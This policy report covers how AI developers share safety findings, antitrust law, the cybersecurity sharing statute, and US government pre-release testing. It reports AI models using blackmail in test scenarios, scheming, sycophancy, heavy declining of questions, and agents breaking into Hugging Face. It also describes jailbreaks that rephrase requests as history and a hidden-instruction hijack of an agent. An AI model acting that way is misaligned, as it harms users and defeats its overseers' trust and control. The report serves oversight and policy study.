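Legal certainty alone would not make sharing worthwhile for a developer. Disclosing a flaw takes staff time, reveals a weakness to competitors and risks a leak. If the developer has already fixed its own model, its competitors get most of the benefit.

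Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of six companies finds one flaw a year that affects all of them. Disclosing a flaw leaves the finder 2 units worse off and each of the other five 1 unit better off. The group gains 3 units overall, but a company that considered only that disclosure would keep quiet. If all six share, each loses 2 units and gains 5, for a net gain of 3. But a company that withholds its own finding while the other five share theirs gains the full 5.

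Reciprocity can solve this if the exchange continues for years. Members can stop sharing with a company that stays silent, and the prospect of losing all future warnings may outweigh what it gains from one year's silence. But withholding is hard to notice because nobody outside a company knows what its testers found, and silence may just mean that they found nothing. The Forum's summaries mention nothing like the compulsory contributions and deposits that Kolt and colleagues had proposed, so the agreement seems to rely on trust within a small group.

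The limits on use reduce what a company loses by sharing. If they stop rivals from exploiting a disclosure commercially, that loss might fall from 2 units to 1. Each company would then gain 4 units when all of them share, but it could still do 1 unit better by staying silent, compared with 2 units better without the limits.

Real companies are also less equal than the six in this example. The developer with the most capable model tends to encounter dangerous capabilities first, so it would share more capability results than it received, and each result would show competitors what they could soon achieve. Sharing jailbreaks benefits companies more evenly, because the same trick often works on several companies' models. Members probably exchange jailbreaks more readily than test results from their newest unreleased models.

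### What the first year produced

The Forum has published little about the first year, but what it has published fits this expectation. According to its February 2026 update, members shared information in all three categories. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and it doesn't mention any particular capability result.

The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack, such as a question about how a virus enters cells. Evaluation datasets accompany the guidance. These may be the most useful product for testing before release, since a member could run them on a model that no customer has seen. The Forum promised to say more about this work later in 2026.

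In May the Forum wrote that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't name any. Meserole told Congress in June that the Forum had successfully established the information-sharing mechanism, which is a claim about setting it up rather than its effects.

Nobody appears to have published a count or an independent assessment of the exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists the original announcement, the February update and the May brief, none of which gives figures on what members exchanged. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the jailbreaks themselves, but a poor reason to withhold aggregate figures, such as how many items members exchanged, how many companies contributed, how soon after discovery they did so, and how many items concerned unreleased models. For now, the claim of concrete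 improvements rests on statements by the Forum, which its members fund.

Governments have gained less from the agreement than companies have. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos continued a nearly two-year trend, but that policymakers had known little about it. The agreement was 14 months old by then, but it covered only the six companies.

The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership, explore suitable sharing with governments, and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May 2026 it was still working on all three. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up or smaller company is a member. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic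 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Using the channel against copying

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed its participation. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the full story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

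The copying works by distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, an outsider breaks the developer's terms of service, sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. Each company sees only the traffic to its own models, so sharing information can help identify who is responsible. Just Security cites a list of useful clues from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, including account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which are prompts converted into codes that companies can match without revealing the text.

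The Forum hasn't said which category covers this work. It fits most easily under threats, which include unauthorised access to a model. The permitted uses include monitoring for such access.

The companies have both commercial and safety reasons to cooperate. Cheap imitations could take their customers, and an unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. A copy can also acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier publishes the copy's weights, the original developer can't monitor or block misuse. Meserole overstated the case when he told Congress that any effort to secure US critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action against adversarial distillation. A water company that repairs its software is safer against attackers whichever model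 they use, and Meserole's testimony also describes criminals and state-linked groups misusing the original American models.

Sharing information about copiers largely avoids the incentive problem. A company that reports a suspicious account admits no fault of its own, and it benefits directly when a rival's information helps it block the same copier. But competitors learn almost nothing about unreleased models this way, because outsiders usually need access to a model before they can copy it.

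The February update dealt mainly with jailbreaks and dual-use prompts, and nobody has published how much of the exchange concerns copying, so one reported use doesn't show that the channel has shifted from safety to commercial defence. The companies had also made little progress in cooperating against copying, because they were unsure what competition law allows. In spoken testimony that Just Security quotes, Meserole said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

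The terms could still allow sharing to drift from its original aim, since a limit to safety and security purposes doesn't exclude security work whose main benefit is commercial. In testimony to a Senate committee on 22 April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommended measures against distillation that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse. That is a sensible standard for such work, and under it a method of detecting distillation is worth sharing if it also detects people seeking help with a weapon. Toner added that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public deal with risks. That excuse would be especially hard to defend for developers that pool information to protect their own intellectual property.

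### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Two Forum members, Anthropic and OpenAI, also ran their internal safety tests on each other's models in June and early July 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August.

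Each company gave the other access to its models through its ordinary developer interface and relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models. The models still had the refusals they had learned in training. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and users of ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have further protections, might not have seen the same behaviour.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. The part that took the most work used a Claude-based program that posed as users and generated thousands of long conversations with the models. Claude then scored the results, and the researchers reviewed examples by hand. They found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests.

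GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse on misuse. When their operating instructions encouraged it, they often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and a plain request was usually enough. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The worst cases, in which a model came to support a user's apparent delusions, were especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. In separate fictional scenarios that gave a model a motive for blackmail, o3 used it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

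OpenAI (2025) found that both Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones. They matched o3's perfect score on a test of whether users could trick a model into revealing a password. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable when testers rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past. On tests of hallucination, meaning confident false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which limited their errors but also made them less useful. Among the models tested, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

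Neither company offered these results as an exact comparison. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and the unfamiliar format led GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's researchers checked many answers on one jailbreak benchmark by hand and concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. The companies also exchanged results before publishing, to avoid major misunderstandings.

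The public got much more from this exercise than from the Forum's channel. Readers could see which models the companies had tested, how, and where the methods fell short. Anthropic also published extracts from harmful conversations after removing the dangerous parts, including the steps GPT-4.1 had given for preparing a biological weapon. But the results came too late to influence the release of any of the six models, and their effect on later models is uncertain. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved on misuse and sycophancy, but the company had already been working on both.

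Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They think publishing test materials for anyone to use is easier to scale. OpenAI found the tests fairly simple to run, but wanted more standardised software and saw a role here for independent evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI.

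The companies later worked on a legally binding version, The Information reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*). Under the proposed terms, each company would get access to the other's commercial models and agree not to keep data from the tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). The draft excluded unreleased models, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*).

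*오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, adds that lawyers worked on the deal early in the year. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had finalized it before OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. On 15 September, Elon Musk proposed that competing laboratories review one another's models before release. The draft would not have allowed such reviews.

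## Competition law and the model of the US cybersecurity sharing statute

A confidentiality agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's controls what companies do with one another's secrets, but competition law (antitrust law in the United States) determines whether competitors may exchange that information at all. Most exchanges of safety test results are probably lawful in both the United States and the European Union. But no court appears to have ruled on one, the penalties for a mistake are heavy, and some information that safety teams routinely handle, such as a planned release date, is close to what the law forbids competitors to share.

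### What US law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A breach requires an agreement, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A developer that decides entirely on its own to delay a model is therefore unlikely to break section 1, even if its rivals later do the same. But the agreement need not be written, and courts can infer one from messages and behaviour.

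Courts judge agreements between competitors by two main standards. Under the per se rule, an agreement to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output is illegal, and courts do not ask whether it did any harm or had a good reason. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

Courts normally judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason, because sharing information is different from agreeing on prices or output. An exchange can still be unlawful. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told one another their latest prices on request, without promising to keep to them. The Supreme Court condemned the practice because it kept prices from falling in a market where a few sellers dominated and products were nearly identical. Frontier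 AI also has few leading sellers, although their products differ more than cardboard boxes do.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. A company could therefore still face a claim from its own customers even if both federal agencies had reassured it.

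### Safety as a justification

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client before the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not permit the argument that competition itself is harmful.

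The ruling is awkward for AI developers because a common argument for cooperation is that competition makes them cut corners. Felstead also warns that commercial rivalry could produce a "race to the bottom" on safety. That may well be true, and Congress could legislate on that basis, but a court is unlikely to accept it as a justification for an agreement to compete less.

Safety can still count in a company's favour if the company shows that the cooperation improves what customers get. Companies that exchange jailbreaks can argue that this makes each company's model better protected, while they still compete on price, quality and speed. Felstead thinks most joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive a competition-law challenge on this basis.

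Cooperation on a public problem can conceal an agreement to work on it slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the technology they were supposed to be developing. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

### What European law adds

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement and exists when companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. One conversation can be enough. In a 2009 case about a meeting of Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that authorities may presume that a company that stays in the market uses what it learns from a competitor. Fines can reach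 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors), some exchanges of information restrict competition "by object", so the Commission need not prove any actual effect. Examples include exchanges about pricing intentions, commercial strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The last example is broad enough that it could cover safety test results, because a test on an unreleased model measures the characteristics of a future product.

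A 2021 case about diesel cars suggests what kinds of technical cooperation between competitors the European Commission allows. The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they had used technical meetings with Daimler on cleaning exhaust gases to agree not to clean better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck of the tank for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, developers could share a way to run a biology test, but they could not agree that none of them would build safeguards stronger than a regulator demands.

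Article 101 also contains an exception that US law lacks in this form. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. The companies must prove all four. A US waiver would not satisfy any of these conditions, so developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with Article 101.

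### One message with five items

Suppose a developer's safety team writes to two competitors six weeks before a launch. The message contains a working jailbreak, the new model's score of 62% on the biology test described earlier, its release date, its planned price, and a proposal that all three companies delay their next models until their safeguards pass a common test.

| Item | United States | European Union | Would aggregation, delay or an intermediary help? |
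|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Low risk under the rule of reason | Low risk if the message reveals little else about the product | An intermediary can hide the sender; aggregation and delay make the warning less useful |
| Test score | Probably lawful, but depends on what it reveals about the product | Uncertain, since it may describe a future product | All three help |
| Release date | Risky, and possible evidence of an agreement | High risk, as part of a commercial strategy | Delay until the public announcement removes most of the risk |
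| Planned price | Very risky, and strong evidence of price-fixing | Likely restriction by object | Only old, aggregated prices would be defensible |
| Proposal to delay | If accepted, probably an output restriction and possibly unlawful per se | Likely restriction by object | None of them cures it |

Information about the jailbreak resembles the technical warnings that security teams in many industries already exchange. It must be shared quickly and in exact detail to be useful, so the usual ways of preventing shared information from harming competition would also make it useless to the recipient.

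A test score is harder to classify because it has both safety and commercial uses. Recipients may need to know that models can now troubleshoot biology experiments, but not how strong a competitor's next product is. An intermediary could collect the scores and report only an average, but in a small group the average can reveal a lot about each company's score. If the average of three companies is 50%, the company that scored 62% can work out that the other two averaged 44%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's exact score. It would be safer for the intermediary to describe the test and report only that at least one recent model had crossed the threshold.

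Until 2023, the US antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for information exchanges among competitors, first written for health care. They normally would not challenge an exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and no company supplied more than a quarter of the data behind any figure. The agencies have withdrawn the rule, but a cautious lawyer would still look for these features. The Forum's six members could meet the five-company minimum. But three months is a long time to wait for news of a dangerous capability, and the model may be on sale by then.

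Companies that share safety test results should leave out release dates and prices, because competitors can fix a weakness without knowing either. Felstead lists projected release dates and pricing plans among the information that could turn a safety exchange into tacit coordination. An outside evaluator may need the release date to schedule its tests, but it can keep that date from the other companies. Passing prices or plans between competitors through an intermediary does not make the exchange lawful, and the intermediary may become liable itself.

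The proposal to delay is the most dangerous item, and Felstead's analysis of a "coordinated pausing" scheme by Alaga and Schuett (2023) shows how the legal risk changes with its form:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, provided that no understanding lies behind the decisions.
- If developers sign a contract to pause whenever one model fails a test, a court could treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se.
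- If each signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when any model fails, the risk remains, because one company's result still stops another's work. Objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the argument for applying the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The FTC has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition even when nobody accepted them. In Europe, a recipient that says nothing and keeps doing business may have to rebut the presumption that it used the information. The recipients should object in writing and keep the last three items away from the people who set prices and launch dates. The sender should have sent the jailbreak in a separate message, since including a legitimate warning doesn't excuse the rest of the message.

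### Where companies can seek reassurance

Competitors who want to cooperate have less antitrust guidance in late 2026 than they had two years earlier. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" where the agencies would ordinarily not intervene. These zones covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, and research ventures that faced at least three independent rival efforts. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

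The agencies asked the public for ideas on a replacement in February 2026. In March, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that clear and stable guidance mattered (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The consultation closed in May, and the blog aicentral later reported in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the agencies had issued no replacement. Felstead doubts that the leading AI developers would have fitted the old safety zones, so they may have lost less from the withdrawal than this suggests. They did lose an official explanation of how the agencies would analyse a collaboration outside those zones.

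The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) still offers partial protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research and testing that companies do under a contract. Companies that notify both agencies of a venture can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times that amount, and may recover legal fees if they win. Felstead thinks designing red-teaming methods together and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

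The Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it would probably not cover a joint pause. It also does not cover exchanging prices, costs or sales figures unless the venture reasonably requires it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise calls the protection partial. Because the Act's main rule refers to a contract, companies that only talk informally may not be protected.

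A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may answer that it does not intend to challenge the plan, decline to state its intentions, or warn that it might sue. It has let comparable plans proceed before. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. A letter covering AI test results would cost little compared with a lawsuit, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

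The closest existing guidance is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the two agencies issued in April 2014. In it, the agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. More than a year later, Congress exempted such exchanges by law, which gave companies certainty about something the agencies already considered largely lawful. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the 2014 statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities but says it doesn't settle questions about release timing or the pace of development.

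### Liability and legal privilege

Developers have legal reasons besides antitrust to withhold test results. If a report warns of a danger and someone later uses the model to cause that harm, a plaintiff can cite the report as proof that the developer knew. Recipients face a similar problem, because a company that received a warning and did nothing looks worse in court than one that never heard of the flaw.

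Companies sometimes have lawyers direct sensitive investigations so that attorney-client privilege protects the discussions from disclosure in a lawsuit. Sending the lawyers' analysis to a competitor usually waives that privilege. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but a shared interest in safer products may be too commercial or too general to qualify. Privilege generally does not protect the underlying facts, so a developer can limit the loss of privilege by sharing a short factual description of the test without its lawyers' assessment of liability.

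An antitrust exemption alone would not address these risks. This is one reason AI proposals often refer to the US cybersecurity sharing statute, which deals with several legal risks together.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and the federal government. An indicator might be the signature of a malicious program or a method of breaking through a security control. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act creates no duty to warn others or to act on a warning. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

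| Protection | What it gives companies | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Competitors may exchange indicators, defensive measures and related help for cybersecurity purposes | It excludes price-fixing, market division, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Liability protection | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving information in line with the Act | It doesn't protect a company from claims over the security failure itself |
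| Public-records exemption | Members of the public cannot obtain shared indicators through federal or state records requests | It applies only to information that companies share under the Act |
| Preservation of privilege | Giving material to the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection | It has no equivalent for material given to a competitor |
| Limit on regulatory use | Regulators may not use shared indicators to take action against a company's lawful activities | Indicators may inform new cybersecurity rules, and regulators may use evidence from other sources |

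The Act would permit sharing some of the jailbreaks in the five-item message, but none of the last three items. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent reveal a customer's files probably counts as an indicator, because it threatens an information system. One that produces instructions for growing a virus probably does not, because it endangers people without affecting how the computer works. The biology score falls outside the Act for the same reason. Even a hacking test score is doubtful, because it measures what a model might do and does not describe a particular threat.

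The Act also excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. This could matter for distillation, the copying method that Forum members have been trying to detect, when a copier only asks a public chatbot many questions. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but he wanted Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks.

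### Whether companies used it

The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system that receives indicators from companies and passes them on. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, so legal protection evidently was not enough to sustain sharing there. The decline is weak evidence about exchanges between companies, which the Act also protects and which nobody has to count.

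Congress limited the Act to ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Since then, lawmakers have revived it only for short periods, through temporary funding bills. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal without his amendment against government pressure on social media companies. One of several competing bills would have protected companies retroactively for the period when the law was not in force.

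Daniel told Roll Call a year after the Act's original expiry that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This suggests that the Act matters more for persuading companies to begin sharing than for keeping an established exchange going. This evidence is weak because the law was in force for much of that year and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore it after a lapse.

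The Act's latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still gave that date on 23 November. The annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version when the coalition of 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November.

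### Copying the exemption for AI

Felstead's November 2025 paper recommends the 2015 Act as a model for AI. It draws on the Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, dated 30 May 2025. Under the draft, companies would not violate antitrust law by exchanging information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" in order to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

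The draft would cover the biology score, which the 2015 Act does not. Its wording could also cover release dates and joint delays, since both relate to a model's risks and supporters of a delay could describe it as "assistance" in reducing them. Congress avoided this problem in 2015 by listing what the exemption did not cover, including future competitive plans. An AI law with the same list would protect the first two items in the example and leave the other three to ordinary antitrust law.

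Felstead also considers having Congress amend the NCRPA to permit joint pauses in response to narrowly defined dangers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Such pauses would restrict output, so the reasons for exempting an exchange of jailbreaks do not automatically apply to them.

Opponents fear that an exemption would shelter collusion. As aicentral points out, the leading developers compete in the same areas where they cooperate on safety. A company that helps decide which test a model must pass can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. The developers also have financial links. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Smaller technology companies and some lawmakers have also questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust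 Waiver*.

Officials of both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies request regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it (cited in Mondaq).

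Supporters can reply that uncertainty deters companies even from lawful exchanges, because a company that expects to win a lawsuit must still consider the cost of defending itself. The Forum members' caution about discussing distillation is some evidence of this. An exemption could deter abuse by excluding commercial plans and keeping the agencies' power to intervene. The agencies can use that power only if they can see what companies exchange, so requiring companies to keep records and open them to inspection would make the reply more convincing.

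The case for a broad exemption is weak for non-sensitive test results. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the findings without one. Updated guidance would address much of the uncertainty about federal enforcement, and limiting damages to actual losses would reduce the threat from private lawsuits. A narrow exemption would help most with urgent exchanges about unreleased models, when companies have no time to request a business review letter and the information reveals details of a future product.

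### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow the pace of development. He wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not think this work required a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* repeats his remarks from Bloomberg, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* gives the same account.

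Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they may have had different conversations in mind. Companies can discuss jailbreaks and test methods under existing law, while an agreement on how fast to develop models would be hard to defend without legislation. OpenAI has not published enough about the talks to show which of these they involved.

The Justice Department has offered to help with the first kind. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. He said that any frontier developer could have a meeting but that none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by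 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed a narrower bill. It would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information on loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, one person familiar with the matter said lawmakers had added the proposal to an annual defence bill.

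Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and news reports and includes no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance, and it presents his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

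The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false, and under the engineers' ruling they don't need to. Their harder task is to prove an agreement, since executives can support the same idea in public and still decide separately what to do. The suit challenges an alleged agreement on pace and doesn't allege that exchanging test results was unlawful. But it could still discourage such exchanges, because a court that let the case proceed could order the companies to hand over the messages they sent each other. The companies' lawyers now have a reason to keep release plans out of safety discussions.

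OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokerage firms. On 13 September, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere had accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

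The proposed body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to later reports. Its tasks would include setting standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information reported that they hoped to launch the body without the order by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

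The missing oversight weakens the comparison with FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Because of such supervision, the Supreme Court has exempted some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust law. But in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), it refused to do so where the commission could not review what the exchange had done. A private AI authority would have no comparable claim to immunity. The White House accord of September 2026 does not change this, because it has no legal force.

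The NCRPA also protects standards organisations that have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. It does not extend this protection to the companies that take part. To qualify, a body run by three developers would have to give others a real share in its decisions.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an employee of a leading maker of boiler safety devices also sat on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme. An AI standards body could likewise be held liable if an employee of one member helped decide that another company's unreleased model had failed a safety test.

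## US government testing before release and the executive order of June 2026

A developer that gives test results to the US government avoids most of the antitrust risk of giving them to a competitor. It still has to consider what officials may do with the information, who else could obtain it, and what would happen if it refused to share. The answers have changed several times since 2023, as the government moved from a reporting duty to agreements with individual companies and then, in 2026, to a voluntary framework whose text it keeps secret.

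### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made mandatory part of what companies had promised the White House. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, several times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, the results of red-teaming and what they had done in response. Until the government wrote testing guidance, the results they had to report included those on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

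The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Critics thought that using the Act for safety testing of commercial AI stretched this purpose. If a company asks for confidentiality, the Act bars officials from disclosing what they collected under this power unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

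In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the Act to compel reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The government does not appear to have published anything the companies reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether any result affected a release.

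### What CAISI receives and returns

The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements remained in effect after Biden's order was revoked because they depended on the companies' consent, not on the order. They give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also works with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and suggests safety improvements.

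CAISI therefore mainly receives access to models. Joint research is hard to do without discussing a developer's own results, but the public descriptions of the agreements don't list any results a company must hand over. Unlike a score sent by a developer, access lets government testers look for what the developer's testers missed.

OpenAI gave an example in September 2025. CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used it to learn how the system worked. It then found two security flaws in the released version that OpenAI's engineers had at first considered harmless. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through hidden instructions, and could then take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one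 business day. Government testing clearly made this product safer, though CAISI found the flaws after launch.

In May 2026 more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. xAI also signed an agreement, and CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

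CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but the public has seen very few of them. In late 2024 the institute published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested jointly with its British counterpart. Its most prominent later reports concern Chinese models with published weights, which anyone can test without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American reference models.

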